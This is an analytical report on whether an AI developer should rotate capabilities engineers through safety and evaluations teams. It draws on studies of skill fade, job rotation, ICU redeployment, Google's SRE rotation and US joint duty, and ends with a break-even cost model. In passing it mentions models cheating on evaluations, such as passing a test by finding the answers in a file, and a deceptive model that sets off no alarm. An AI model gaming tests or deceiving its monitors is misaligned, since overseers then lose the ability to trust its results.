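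The finding that carries over best to an AI developer is that people lose skills they don't use. It holds for students, soldiers and medical staff, and for tasks as different as typing and first aid. Most of the evidence on skill fade also comes from laboratories, but Arthur and colleagues found almost the same loss for realistic tasks as for artificial ones (0.93 against 0.98). A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a single posting won't prepare someone indefinitely.

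The number of months is much less certain, because nobody has measured how fast judgement about AI safety fades. A company with a rotation could find out by testing some engineers three months after their postings, others after six and others after twelve. It would need to test different engineers each time, because taking one test is practice for the next.

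## Workplace studies of what job rotation costs and yields

Studies of real firms follow people in skilled jobs for years, whereas most of the experiments used students in short sessions. But the workplace studies usually measure output indirectly, through pay, promotions, annual ratings and staff opinions. The two most detailed studies also cover moves from which people seldom came back. Together, the studies show what kinds of cost a company should expect from rotation, but they don't justify a cost figure for an AI developer.

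### Four separate costs

If the RL engineer spends twelve weeks with the evaluations team, her company loses output in four ways. Her home team does without her. She works slowly at first because she is still learning. The people who teach her and check her work have less time for their own. When she returns, she is slower than before until she catches up with what changed while she was away.

If a company counts all twelve weeks of a researcher's missing RL work as a loss, it should count the evaluations work she did in that time as a gain. Her slow start already reduced that gain, so subtracting it separately would count it twice.

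Her usual team loses more work the longer she is away, but she has to start and return only once per posting. Six two-week visits would therefore probably result in more lost work than one twelve-week visit, even if each start was easier than the one before.

### What finance staff reported

*Career-Related Antecedents and Outcomes of Job Rotation* (Campion, Cheraskin and Stevens, 1994) studied 255 finance staff at the pharmaceutical company Eli Lilly, where Cheraskin worked. It combined personnel records with a questionnaire that 87% of staff completed. On average, people moved sideways into a new job every 2.3 years, and they didn't usually return to their old jobs. By the definitions given earlier, most of these moves were therefore permanent transfers rather than rotations.

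Staff rated possible costs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

| Effect of rotation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| More time spent learning jobs | 4.19 |
| More mistakes while learning | 4.19 |
| Higher training costs | 3.98 |
| More work for the team that loses the employee | 3.89 |
| Lower productivity in the team that loses the employee | 3.82 |
| More work for the team that gains the employee | 3.24 |
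| Lower productivity in the team that gains the employee | 3.18 |

These ratings measure how strongly people agreed that a cost exists, not how large it is. Everyone could agree that newcomers make more mistakes even if the mistakes were trivial. Managers and executives, who probably see more of the disruption, gave the workload and productivity costs a higher average rating than other professionals did (3.75 against 3.46).

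Staff at Eli Lilly thought rotation hurt the team that lost someone more than the team that gained someone. This makes sense if the first team had a vacancy and the second had just filled one. But an evaluations team that hosts a visitor may have had no vacancy. It gets an extra worker who also needs teaching, so the Eli Lilly ratings may understate the burden on a host team.

The closest thing to a hard number on vacancies is a budgeting rule at Eli Lilly, which cut every unit's budget by 3% to reflect the pay it saved while jobs stood empty. That is about 1.6 weeks of pay per job each year. At 0.44 sideways moves per person per year, this would mean 3.5 weeks of vacancy per move if sideways moves caused every vacancy. Promotions and resignations must have caused some, so the true figure is lower. The rule also measures saved pay, not lost work. The RL team's gap would last the whole twelve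 weeks unless a colleague covered it.

Filling an empty job by rotation also left another job empty. Before the survey, Campion and colleagues interviewed 26 executives, whose most common complaint was that people rotated too fast and the company couldn't slow them down. The researchers suspected that the company had more jobs than employees, and that constant movement hid the shortage. Two executives said rotation let the company "spread the pain" of understaffing. An AI developer can avoid this chain of vacancies by keeping each visitor's job open, but the visitor's home team is then short-staffed for longer.

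Staff thought rotation improved 17 of 19 kinds of knowledge and skill, and they rated the improvement in technical skills highest. People who had moved more often didn't rate the technical improvement any higher (a correlation of 0.01), but they did give higher ratings to the improvement in business knowledge (0.27) and administrative skills (0.24). Nobody tested the skills themselves. These findings are weak evidence that the RL engineer's posting would teach her a technical job, as it is meant to.

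Employees who rotated more often also got promotions and pay rises faster. After controlling for tenure, education and performance, one standard deviation more rotation was associated with 0.12 standard deviations more promotion and 0.20 more salary growth. It is hard to tell whether rotation caused these gains, mainly because the study looked at a single point in time in a company that valued rotation. Managers may have rotated people they already planned to promote.

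One executive complained that "people often do not have to implement their own plans," and the complaint applies directly to short postings. A visiting engineer could design an evaluation and return to her old job before anyone discovered that the model could cheat on it. She would miss the chance to learn from the flaw, and a permanent colleague would have to repair the test. The finance staff wanted about 30 months between moves, roughly ten times the length of a three-month posting.

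### Movers and the colleagues who stayed

Bidwell and Keller (2025), in *Stepping Sideways to Step up*, made a more careful comparison, using personnel records from a large American healthcare company for 2009 to 2016. They matched each person who moved sideways with colleagues who stayed put that year and had the same job title, unit, latest performance rating and starting year in the job. This produced 396 matched groups and 5,350 yearly records. Bidwell and Keller left out the company's formal rotation programmes for recent graduates, so the moves they studied had no planned end date.

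They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (movers' average after − movers' average before) − (stayers' average after − stayers' average before)

If movers' ratings fall from 5.6 to 5.5 while stayers' ratings rise from 5.6 to 5.7, the estimated effect is −0.2. Subtracting the stayers' change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a year in which managers rated everyone generously.

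In the first year after a move, movers' ratings fell by 0.07 standard deviations relative to stayers' ratings. The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.21 to +0.07, so the true effect could be a modest drop or a small gain. By the second year, the difference had almost disappeared.

Ratings may hide much of the slow start, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. Managers at this company gave ratings once a year, in November, so someone who struggled for two months after a spring move could have recovered by then. Managers may also make allowances for newcomers, so a rating could hold steady while output drops. The new managers had also picked these people. Among managerial staff who applied to move sideways in a given year and weren't promoted instead, only 32% succeeded. An evaluations team that has to accept whoever the RL team sends should expect a slower start.

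Movers saw no pay gain for two years, but by the fourth year they earned over 8% more than stayers and had risen almost a fifth of a pay grade further. The gains came from people who changed to a different kind of work, as an engineer moving from RL to evaluations would. People who only changed business unit showed no clear gain in pay or grade. Movers' performance ratings didn't improve even in later years, so Bidwell and Keller concluded that better performance doesn't explain the promotions. They suggest that movers developed and demonstrated a wider range of skills, which companies value when filling senior jobs. An engineer could therefore benefit from a posting without her company getting more work from her.

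Movers were also more likely to leave the company. This is weak evidence against the idea that rotation would help an AI developer keep its engineers, though people who apply for new jobs inside a company may already be restless.

Breadth doesn't always help a career. Bidwell and Keller cite a study of civil servants by Ferguson and Hasan, in which those who had rotated through more specialisms waited longer for promotion. But they also cite work by Fahrenkopf and colleagues, who found that groups joined by generalists from elsewhere in the organisation did better than groups joined by specialists, so an engineer who has spent years on one part of pretraining may be harder to place than her seniority suggests.

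Bidwell's earlier study of an American investment bank, *Paying More to Get Less*, compared people who entered similar jobs by different routes. Workers promoted from inside performed better than outside hires for two years, but those who changed level and group at the same time did worse than other internal movers. Knowing the company helps, but some of the advantage seems to come from knowing the particular group and its work. The RL engineer would join an evaluations team with knowledge of the company, but not of the group or its work.

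### Who firms choose to move

A comparison between people who moved and people who didn't mixes two things:

observed gap = effect of the move + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose a posting reduces an engineer's output by 5% over the following six months. If the company sends engineers who would otherwise have produced 8% more than their colleagues, comparing the two groups shows a gain of 3%. If it sends engineers who would have produced 8% less, the same comparison shows a loss of 13%.

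Firms seem to choose in both ways. Eli Lilly didn't require every employee to rotate (Campion 1996, *Study Clarifies Job-rotation Benefits*), and its better-rated staff moved more often (a correlation of 0.25). This correlation is ambiguous, because a company that wants people to move may give higher ratings to those who do.

Kampkötter, Harbring and Sliwka (2018), in *Job rotation and employee performance*, followed employees in financial services over time and found that weaker performers moved more often but generally improved little, while stronger performers moved less often but improved considerably within two years. A single average would hide this difference, and a company that rotated only its weakest engineers might wrongly conclude that rotation doesn't work.

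Following the same person over time controls for differences in ability that stay constant, but not for those that change. If managers move people after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better with or without the move. If they move people who are improving quickly, the improvement would have continued anyway. The main threat to this study is that managers may have moved strong performers to prepare them for promotion, in which case their later success partly reflects those plans. Bonuses, which the study examines, are also an imperfect sign of performance, since they can depend on what a new manager expects and can afford.

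A firm's reason for rotating people affects whom it sends. Eriksson and Ortega (2006), in *The Adoption of Job Rotation*, combined a survey of private firms in Denmark with records that link employers to their employees, and tested three possible reasons:

- Rotation makes employees more versatile.
- Rotation shows the employer what each person is good at.
- Rotation relieves boredom.

Eriksson and Ortega rejected boredom as the reason firms adopt rotation and found support for the two reasons that involve learning. They didn't estimate what firms gain from rotation. Their explanation is also limited because firms that rotate staff may differ from other firms in ways that neither the survey nor the records capture.

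The second reason comes from an economic theory in Ortega's 2001 paper *Job rotation as a learning mechanism*, which compares rotation with keeping each person in one job for a whole career. It shows that a firm gains more from rotation when it is more uncertain about its employees and about which activities will be profitable. Both conditions fit an AI developer that doesn't know which of its RL engineers have research taste, or which safety methods will work. On this theory, a disappointing posting still has some value because the company learns whom not to put in charge of an alignment project. But a company with this motive would send the people it knows least about, often recent hires, and comparing them with long-serving colleagues would confuse the effect of the posting with the effect of inexperience.

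If an AI developer asked the head of its RL team for a volunteer a month before a launch, that manager would offer the engineer the team could most easily spare, while the head of evaluations would ask for the best one. The result of any later comparison would depend on which manager got their choice.

A company could avoid the problem by drawing lots for the order of postings. If twenty engineers volunteered, ten could go in the first half of the year and ten in the second, and the company could compare the first ten with those still waiting. With ten people in each group, though, the comparison would reveal only large effects.

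### Software teams

Software engineers depend heavily on knowing a codebase and which colleagues understand each part of it, so evidence from finance may understate what they lose by moving. Santos, da Silva and colleagues interviewed managers and engineers at a large software organisation that regularly moved people between projects (*Building a Theory of Job Rotation in Software Engineering from an Instrumental Case Study*, 2016). Participants described more variety and chances to learn, but also a heavier mental workload and poorer performance. These are self-reports, like the Eli Lilly ratings, and don't include an estimate of lost output.

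Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, used project records from an Indian software services company. They measured team familiarity as the average number of times each pair of team members had worked together before. Teams with more familiarity performed better, as did teams whose members had spent longer in their roles. Years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance. The main difficulty in concluding that familiarity improves performance is that managers may keep successful teams together, so good performance may also increase familiarity.

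The measure shows how much one move disturbs a small team. For a team of *N* people:

familiarity = total past projects shared by all pairs / [*N*(*N* − 1)/2]

Suppose the RL engineer's team has six members, and each of its 15 pairs has worked together on four projects, so its familiarity is 4. If a stranger replaces her, five pairs drop to zero and familiarity falls to 40/15, or about 2.7. When all pairs are equally familiar, replacing one of *N* members with a stranger removes 2/*N* of the team's familiarity, which is a third for a team of six and a sixth for a team of twelve. If nobody replaces her, familiarity stays at 4, but five people have to do the work of six.

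Familiarity also falls in the host team. If she joins six evaluators who also average four shared projects, the team's average drops from 4 to 60/21, or about 2.9. On a second visit, she would already have worked with them. This is a reason to send an engineer back to the same host team instead of a new one each time, even though she would then learn fewer kinds of safety work. It also suggests that her return to the RL team will be easier than her start with the evaluators, provided her old colleagues are still there.

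AI coding tools may have changed some of this since. A newcomer can now ask an agent to search and explain an unfamiliar codebase instead of asking a colleague, which should shorten her slow start and save supervisors some time. Supervisors could still lose time overall if newcomers produce more work that looks finished but needs checking. Her own team also loses more output while she is away if the tools would have made her more productive there.

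### How far the figures go

The evidence for the four costs is very uneven.

| Cost | Best evidence | Measured or only reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's absence | Staff agreed that the losing team did less and worked harder; 3% budget cut for empty jobs (Campion and colleagues) | Reported; the budget cut measures pay |
| Slow start in the host team | Ratings 0.07 standard deviations lower in the first year (Bidwell and Keller) | Measured, but only through managers' ratings |
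| Supervisors' time | Staff agreed that training costs rose, and agreed weakly that the gaining team had more work (Campion and colleagues) | Reported |
| Slow return | None in either study, since people rarely went back | Neither |

The one measured figure, a drop of 0.07 standard deviations in ratings, cannot be reliably converted into weeks of lost work. If a standard deviation in ratings were worth 40% of an average worker's output, the drop would equal about a week and a half of lost work over the year, and the pessimistic end of the confidence interval would equal about four and a half weeks. But the 40% is an assumption, raters may have made allowances for newcomers, and the movers were people whom a new manager had wanted. These estimates also leave out the absence, the supervisors' time and the return.

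These studies therefore don't justify any particular range of costs for an AI developer. But they make it unreasonable to assume that the costs are zero or that the host team bears most of them. They also give little reason to expect a newcomer to remain much less effective for a year, at least in ordinary corporate jobs and when both sides have agreed to the move.

The slowdown after an engineer returns has the least evidence, but it may be the easiest drawback for a developer to measure for itself. The RL team already has records of how long the engineer took to build a working environment before she left, and how often reviewers sent her work back. It could compare these with the same measures for her first few environments after she returned, and for those her colleagues built in the same weeks.

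## Organisations that train staff in advance for redeployment

Most of the firms in these workplace studies moved people to develop them or to fill vacancies. An AI developer would be preparing for an emergency, which is closer to what some other organisations have done. Hospitals moved nurses and doctors into intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google's Mission Control programme lends product developers to the teams that keep its services running. The US armed forces and intelligence agencies require people to serve outside their own organisation before they can reach senior posts. None of these organisations appears to have measured whether people with an earlier posting became useful faster than equally good colleagues without one, but they provide evidence on how much supervision newcomers need, how long a posting has to last, and why managers agree to release people.

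### Hospitals and intensive care

When COVID-19 filled intensive care units (ICUs), hospitals brought in staff from operating theatres, wards, clinics and research. Some had worked in an ICU before and others had not, so this is the nearest available test of the claim behind rotation.

No published study appears to have compared hospital staff trained before a surge with those trained during it. A proper test would give one of two similar groups of ward nurses a month in the ICU well before a surge, then record how soon the nurses in each group could care for a patient without close supervision. *Strengthening the ICUs' human resource‐related responses to Covid‐19*, a review of the pandemic's first year, found no high-quality evidence that moving people into ICU roles outside their usual scope of practice works.

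Hospitals moved staff quickly during COVID-19. *Nursing Leadership During COVID-19* describes an American military hospital where nurses from other departments took online modules, practised for two hours on a mannequin, and then had a short orientation with an ICU nurse. A British nurse quoted in *Redeployment and changes in working patterns of healthcare workers during COVID-19* had at most a day of training and was in intensive care the next day. She forgot the training as soon as she walked in, and felt that her years of nursing helped her more. She would have liked to visit the unit and try on the protective equipment first.

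Earlier training could have made this nurse more useful in the ICU, but it could hardly have got her there sooner. An AI developer can change several hundred people's reporting lines in a day, so it should measure onboarding time to judge how ready it is. The visit the nurse wanted would also be easy to offer. A capabilities engineer could spend a day with the evaluations team, get access to its systems and meet the person she would report to. She would learn very little about judging a model, but she would lose less of her first week after a redeployment.

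Most of the evidence on competence comes from staff rating their own confidence. *Mixed methods evaluation of the impact of the COVID-19 ICU remote-learning rehabilitation* describes a one-day course on helping ICU patients recover, which 805 people completed. Their average confidence rose from 2.78 to 4.14 out of 5, but these ratings have the same weakness as the self-ratings from ARENA's course. The teachers were critical care staff who had to stay away from patients because of the risk to their own health, so the course took no supervisors off the wards. An AI developer could similarly keep its supervisors free during an emergency by recording its lessons beforehand.

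Over half of the nurses surveyed in *Nursing Graduates’ Preparedness for Practice* thought their education hadn't prepared them for the pandemic. Those who had attended competency classes were more likely to feel prepared. But so were nurses with more education and more work experience, and some of the classes dealt with COVID-19 itself, so the survey can't isolate the effect of training in advance.

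#### Staff who had worked in an ICU before

Hospitals valued past experience when they decided whom to send. At the hospital trust in *The organization and impacts of clinical research delivery workforce redeployment*, research nurses who had once worked in an ICU went back early in the first wave, some after many years away. Many colleagues who weren't registered nurses joined teams that turned patients over in bed. *‘That’s kind of under my work blanket’* reports that all the doctors and many of the nurses who went from a British children's hospital to adult ICUs had intensive care experience, though mainly with children. Staff there stayed in their new roles for a few days to four and a half months.

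These choices show what managers believed, which is weaker evidence than a measured difference in performance. The research nurses had also held ICU jobs, so even if they recovered their skills within days, an engineer who had spent only three months with an evaluations team might not.

The research nurses had experience of intensive care but were reluctant to return to it. They had chosen to leave, and some had disliked the work. They agreed to go back, but the manager who told them remembered "lots of tears". An AI developer that keeps a list of everyone who has done a safety posting should ask each of them, before an emergency, whether they would go back.

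A list of staff members' relevant experience might be worth having even without a rotation. Qatif Central Hospital in Saudi Arabia grouped its nurses into those with adult ICU experience, those from other critical care, those from areas that carry out procedures, and the rest. A systematic review cited in *Supervision of redeployed surgical trainees during the COVID-19 pandemic* listed induction, sustained training, and identifying and using people's existing skills as features of successful redeployment. An AI developer could record which of its RL engineers have built an evaluation in an afternoon.

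#### How many newcomers one supervisor can take

*Nursing Surge Capacity Strategies for Management of Critically Ill Adults with COVID-19* recommended that each ICU nurse train one reassigned nurse while caring for patients together. *A Nursing Care Model for Surge Capacity Management in Intensive Care Units* describes a hospital in Qatif that went from 20 ICU beds to 50 and deployed 70 nurses. Twenty were ICU nurses acting as preceptors, or supervising teachers, 30 had experience in other critical care, and 20 had just taken a rapid course. Each preceptor therefore had 2.5 newcomers instead of the recommended one, but the ratio falls to one if the nurses from other critical care needed no teaching. Related experience may therefore have let the hospital manage with fewer supervisors, which is one of the intended benefits of rotation.

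These ratios can be compared with the earlier arithmetic about a pause. If each member of the safety staff can take *n* newcomers, a company that wants a share *t* of its people in safety work has to start from:

safety share beforehand = *t* / (*n* + 1)

To reach a target of 50% of staff in safety work, the one-to-one rule requires 25% to be there already, and Qatif's ratio of 2.5 requires 14%. The 10% that the LessWrong commenter proposed is too low by either standard. But a safety team could probably accept more newcomers per supervisor than an ICU, because a nurse's mistake can kill a patient within minutes, while a colleague can check an engineer's evaluation before anyone relies on it.

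#### Why hospitals had an easier task

Hospitals could limit what newcomers did because medicine has licences and well-defined procedures. *COVID-19*, an article of lessons for redeployed junior doctors, cites guidance that doctors without prior training wouldn't have to put a breathing tube into a patient. They could still interpret data or insert a thin tube, called a cannula, into a vein. No licence exists for testing AI models, but a developer could write a similar list of what newcomers may do. A newcomer might run standard evaluations from her first week but have no say in whether a result is good enough to resume training the model. The developer would have to avoid relaxing the list under pressure, whereas several US states relaxed their rules on supervising health workers.

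Public hospitals also don't fall behind a competitor when they lend staff to the ICU, and once the emergency began, everyone knew which skill it would require. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, Singapore had prepared for another outbreak, mainly by strengthening infection control. *Being Prepared During the Evolving COVID-19 Pandemic* credits this with making Singapore's public hospitals readier, although they still had to train staff in a hurry in 2020. Infection control is useful in any outbreak. Its nearest equivalent in AI safety is probably evaluations, which are useful whatever caused the pause.

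### Google's Mission Control

Google's Mission Control programme places engineers from product development in a site reliability engineering (SRE) team for six months. Newson (2016), in *Adventures in SRE-land*, wrote that its goal was to increase the number of engineers who understand how to build and operate a highly reliable service at Google's scale. Site reliability engineers keep Google's services running. They take turns being on call to deal with failures, but they spend more than half their time writing software that removes manual work, so that their number doesn't have to grow as fast as the services do.

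In Container Solutions' *Jennifer Mace on How Google Does SRE*, Google engineer Jennifer Mace explained that any developer can join the company's rotation through site reliability engineering (SRE) with a manager's permission. At the end, participants return to their old team or transfer to an SRE team, not necessarily the one that hosted them. This is the closest known match to a rotation through safety teams, because it teaches software engineers who already know the company to look for ways a system can fail, which their usual jobs give them less reason to do.

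Paul Newson's posting shows how long the learning can take. He had worked at Google for about six years and had once been on call for Cloud Storage, a product he helped to build. In May 2016 he joined the site reliability engineers for Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual computers. Two months later, he said in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *Site Reliability Engineering with Paul Newson* that he was learning a new programming language. He had also helped plan the public launch of a new region of data centres, mostly by writing down what more experienced colleagues told him. He wasn't yet on call, but hoped to be by the next quarter, about five months after he arrived.

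Eight months after joining the team, Paul Newson described his several weeks as first responder in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast's *SRE II with Paul Newson*. Before that, he had worked on projects, shadowed colleagues and served as backup. When a serious failure happened on his watch, his job was to get the right people working on it and to judge when to ask for help, and he repaired nothing himself.

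A twelve-week posting would have ended before Newson took his first shift. One volunteer's timetable is weak evidence, and his case was unusual because his permanent job was explaining Google's products to outside programmers. Responding alone to a failure in a live service is also harder than running a standard evaluation. But he knew the company well and had been on call before, and the six-month programme still took him eight months. If learning to run evaluations is at all similar, an engineer might contribute to projects within weeks but need half a year before anyone leaves her in charge.

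#### Half of them stay

About half of the engineers who do a Mission Control rotation choose to remain SREs. This helps the host teams, because Google finds SREs hard to hire, but the product teams lose those engineers permanently. If an AI developer saw the same rate, about five of every ten engineers sent to its evaluations team would stay there, and the other five would return with some training. Only those who returned would add to the reserve for an emergency, and they might be the ones who liked the work least, as was true of some of the research nurses.

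Mace thought the engineers who return help Google too, because they build reliability into new features from the start. An AI developer might benefit similarly from RL engineers who return from safety teams. But Google hasn't published data on this benefit, on the output that product teams lose, or on whether former participants help more quickly in a crisis. It reports only the share of participants who stay, which is a better measure of recruitment than of readiness.

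Google makes it easy for developers to return from reliability work. An interview on Google's SRE site describes free transfer between development and SRE teams, with the same performance standards for both. A developer who takes part has less reason to fear that six months of reliability work will count for nothing at her next review. The freedom to leave also gives SREs some power. If a product is very hard to run, they can move to another team, and its developers may have to run it themselves. Evaluators at an AI company would have similar power if they could refuse to test a model whose developers ignored their warnings.

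#### Cheaper training for people who stay put

Many Google engineers who aren't SREs also go on call, and sending them all on a six-month posting would be impractical. *Get Your Non-SREs Oncall Ready!* (van Winkel and Lipinski, 2024) describes a shorter course based on Google's week-long SRE orientation. It keeps the best part, exercises in which students deal with a broken system, and needs no day-to-day work from the education team. According to van Winkel and Lipinski's slides, engineers who are about to go on call get an automatic invitation. The students' main difficulty was forming groups across time zones, so Google built a service to match them.

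An AI developer could copy this for most of its capabilities staff and keep long postings for the few who would lead a team in an emergency. The exercises would replace the broken website with a broken evaluation, such as a test that a model passes by finding the answers in a file. Google's experience also supports regular practice. *Training Site Reliability Engineers* (Petoff, van Winkel et al., 2019) sets a target of fewer than two incidents per on-call shift, but not close to zero, because people who never practise forget how to respond.

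Site reliability has clearer standards than AI safety. A team can decide that 99.9% of requests must succeed, count the failures, and respond to an emergency in a set order by judging the impact, limiting it, then removing the cause. Nobody has an equally good threshold for a model's honesty, and a deceptive model may not set off an alarm. Google also had roughly 2,000 site reliability engineers by 2016, so it had far more people who could host visiting staff than most safety teams do. But its cloud business has close competitors, so competition alone doesn't rule out six-month postings.

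### Joint duty in the US government

Mission Control depends on managers giving permission. In the US armed forces, the equivalent of managers preferred to keep their best people, and Congress overruled them. It passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 1986 to address long-standing problems in operations involving several services, such as the Army and the Navy. According to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the act required officers to serve in at least one joint post, a job concerned with the work of more than one service, before they could compete for promotion to general or admiral.

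The intelligence agencies first tried a version without the promotion rule, which began in February 2000 and failed. A CIA account of the programme attributes the failure to the missing rule, because few people saw a posting to another agency as a route to promotion and many thought it would damage their careers. OODA Loop's *Going Purple* reports an official's alternative explanation, that voluntary postings had lacked structure and uniformity. The agencies then introduced a promotion requirement and a more uniform programme together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

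The table shows the original rules, as GAO's *Joint Officer Management* and the intelligence agencies' guidance in *ICPG 601.1* set them out. The current programme, described in ODNI's *What is the IC Civilian Joint Duty Program?*, still requires one posting. (ODNI is the office that coordinates the agencies.)

| | Armed forces | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for promotion to | General or admiral | Civilian posts above GS-15, the top ordinary pay grade |
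| Minimum length | 3.5 years up to colonel or Navy captain; 3 years for generals and admirals | 12 months |
| Postings required | At least one | One |
| Exceptions | Waivers | Waivers for people, exemptions for posts |

#### Resistance, and what the auditors found

The Defense Department proposed shortening postings to three years for officers up to colonel and two for generals and admirals. GAO's *Military Personnel* lists the department's reasons, including crowded careers, limited time and the difficulty of finding available officers. GAO replied that each service typically had enough time outside combat jobs for the 3.5-year postings, though three years for generals and admirals would require significant changes.

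The department's argument that shorter postings let more people gain experience was stronger than a complaint about busy schedules. With a fixed number of joint posts, cutting the length from 3.5 years to 3 lets 17% more officers pass through, and cutting it from 3 years to 2 lets 50% more through. Similarly, an AI developer with ten places on its evaluations team can train 20 people a year for six months each or 40 for three months each. But if people need five months to become independent, none of the 40 may get that far.

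The promotion rule seems to have discouraged managers from sending only the people they could most easily spare. *DOD's Implementation of Joint Officer Personnel Policies*, an early GAO review, found that officers in joint posts generally matched or exceeded headquarters staff on indicators of quality, with exceptions among Army and Air Force colonels and Navy captains. The services didn't consistently meet their promotion targets for joint officers.

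Fifteen years after the act, the department still complied with it only in part. GAO's *A Strategic Approach Is Needed to Improve Joint Officer Development* (2003) reported that in fiscal year 2001 the department failed to fill a record 311 of 808 critical joint posts with joint specialists, who needed both joint education and joint experience. Another GAO report found that only a third of officers in joint posts had completed both stages of that education. The department was promoting more people with joint experience, but it still relied on waivers for one in four promotions to general or admiral.

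The rule was evidently better at getting people into joint posts than at getting them trained. The intelligence agencies had similar trouble. At one stage their programme had gone through five chiefs in three years, and ODNI had not formally set up the training that its own guidance called for. These audits count postings, courses and promotions, but they don't show whether officers with joint experience adapted faster to a sudden change of assignment, which is what an AI developer would want to know.

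Still, the joint duty requirement has lasted. ODNI issued its new *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program Implementation Guidance* in January 2025. Task & Purpose reported on a Pentagon memo about assessing officers' joint warfighting experience. One analyst called the memo an evolution of existing law and policy, and said joint assignments usually last about two years.

#### A promotion rule at an AI developer

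A company could require a posting to a safety team before anyone becomes a research lead. Ambitious engineers would then ask to go, and the head of an RL team couldn't keep them back without holding up their careers. The safety teams would probably get stronger engineers this way than by asking for volunteers.

But an army officer who dislikes the joint duty rule has no other American army to join, whereas an RL engineer can quickly move to another AI developer. Congress also imposed joint duty on services that wanted less of it, and taxpayers covered the cost. A company would impose the rule on itself and could suspend it whenever a launch was late. The rule would also affect only staff who want promotion, and many well-paid engineers may be content without it.

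A single posting early in a career would do little for readiness, because skills fade without practice. The company could instead require a posting or refresher within the previous two years, and give candidates credit for it only after they have run an evaluation alone. It should also publish how many exceptions it grants. If one research lead in four has a waiver, the engineers below them will soon conclude that the rule matters little.

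## Calculating the cost in output and the gain in speed

No AI developer has published the data needed to tell whether the benefits of a rotation would outweigh the lost output. But a company can run the calculation with its own guesses and see which of them matter most. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a study. If each engineer spends eight weeks with a safety team every two years, the programme breaks even when the chance of a crisis in those two years is about 25%. That threshold depends heavily on how long the crisis lasts and how many newcomers the safety teams can supervise. Some designs that use less staff time do nearly as well or better per hour spent.

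### The cost of a posting

Suppose a company has 200 capabilities engineers, and each spends 8 weeks with a safety team every 104 weeks. They spend 8/104, or 7.7%, of their time away from capabilities work, so about 15 of them are away at once. For each engineer, the cost over the two-year cycle is:

*C* = *w*(1 − *q*) + *s* + *m*

- *w* is the number of weeks she is away.
- *q* is the value of a week of her safety work during the posting, as a share of a week of her usual work. It already includes her slow start.
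- *s* is the number of weeks of work she loses while catching up on her return.
- *m* is the number of weeks that host staff spend teaching her and checking her work.

If *w* is 8, *q* is 0.4, and *s* and *m* are both 1, then *C* = 8 × 0.6 + 1 + 1 = 6.8 weeks. For all 200 engineers, that is 1,360 weeks, or 6.5% of their time in a cycle.

The workplace studies don't give values for *q*, *s* or *m*. A company could measure *s* and *m*, but *q* also depends on how much it values safety work. A manager who cares only about the next model's performance would set *q* to zero, which raises the cost to 10 weeks. Someone who thinks the company neglects safety might set it above 1. At 1.25 the cost falls to zero, so the company loses nothing overall even if no crisis comes.

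### The gain in a crisis

Suppose an engineer who has never been posted to a safety team needs 12 weeks of onboarding in a crisis, and one who has just finished a posting needs 3. The posting saves 9 weeks at first, but skills fade. If 60% of the gain remains on average, the posting saves 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 weeks, and the engineer needs 6.6 weeks of onboarding instead of 12.

The company collects this gain only if there is a crisis, but a week of safety work is then worth more than usual. Call the weeks saved *G*, the chance of a crisis in each two-year cycle *p*, and the value of a week of safety work in a crisis *v*, measured in ordinary weeks of capabilities work. The programme breaks even when *p* × *v* × *G* = *C*, or:

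*p* = *C* / (*v* × *G*)

If *v* is 5, the break-even chance is 6.8 / (5 × 5.4), or 25%. If skills didn't fade at all, it would be 6.8 / (5 × 9), or 15%.

The 60% is generous. At the forgetting rate given earlier for accuracy, an engineer would keep only about 29% of her gain on average between postings, and the break-even chance would double to 51%. At the slower rate for combined measures of skill, she would keep half, and the chance would be 30%. Refreshers would let her keep more, but they would also add to the lost output.

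The drop from 12 weeks to 3 is also a guess, and it doesn't fit every safety job. If onboarding for routine evaluations takes an engineer 4 weeks without a posting and 1 week with one, the posting saves only 1.8 weeks after fading, and the break-even chance is 76%. An eight-week posting may also make little difference to someone who has to lead research. The example suits work between these extremes, such as designing a new evaluation with some guidance.

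The next table shows the break-even chance for other values of *q* and *v*, with 5.4 weeks saved in every case.

| Value of a crisis week (*v*) | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary week | Never | Never | 67% |
| 2 ordinary weeks | 93% | 63% | 33% |
| 5 ordinary weeks | 37% | 25% | 13% |
| 10 ordinary weeks | 19% | 13% | 7% |

Doubling the value of visitors' work from 0.4 to 0.8 nearly halves the break-even chance. A company can influence that value by giving visitors real projects, but it can only guess what a week is worth in a crisis that hasn't happened.

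The chance *p* also covers only a crisis in which the company redeploys this engineer to the kind of work she trained for. Anthropic redeployed about 150 people in 2026, so a 25% chance of some redeployment within two years doesn't seem high, but that redeployment mostly needed security engineering. If the chance of a crisis is 40% and half of all crises need her skill, *p* is 20%, and the programme falls just short of breaking even. If one in five engineers has left by the time of the crisis, the average saving drops to 4.3 weeks and the break-even chance rises to 31%.

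### Short crises

The saving of 5.4 weeks assumes that the crisis lasts at least 12 weeks. In an 8-week crisis, an engineer with no posting is still onboarding at the end and contributes nothing. An engineer with a posting finishes onboarding after 6.6 weeks and contributes for the remaining 1.4, so the break-even chance is 97%. In a 10-week crisis, the posting adds 3.4 weeks of work and the break-even chance is 40%. If the crisis ends within 6.6 weeks, the posting adds nothing.

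A short crisis might be more intense. If a week of safety work in the 8-week crisis were worth 20 ordinary weeks instead of 5, the break-even chance would be 24%, about the same as in the main example.

In practice newcomers become productive gradually. If their output rises steadily from zero to normal over the onboarding time, they lose the equivalent of half that time. This assumption makes rotation look worse for long crises and slightly better for short ones. In a long crisis the posting then saves only 2.7 weeks, and the break-even chance doubles to 50%. In the 8-week crisis it saves 2.0 weeks instead of 1.4, because a trained engineer already contributes something in the first month.

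### How many people the safety teams can supervise

The formula covers one engineer at a time, but in a crisis all 200 would need supervision at once. Suppose the safety teams have 20 people who can supervise, and each can take two visitors. They could host 40 engineers at a time, so all 200 could complete a posting in five eight-week cohorts, or 40 weeks. If the company moved all 200 at once without preparation, each supervisor would have ten newcomers.

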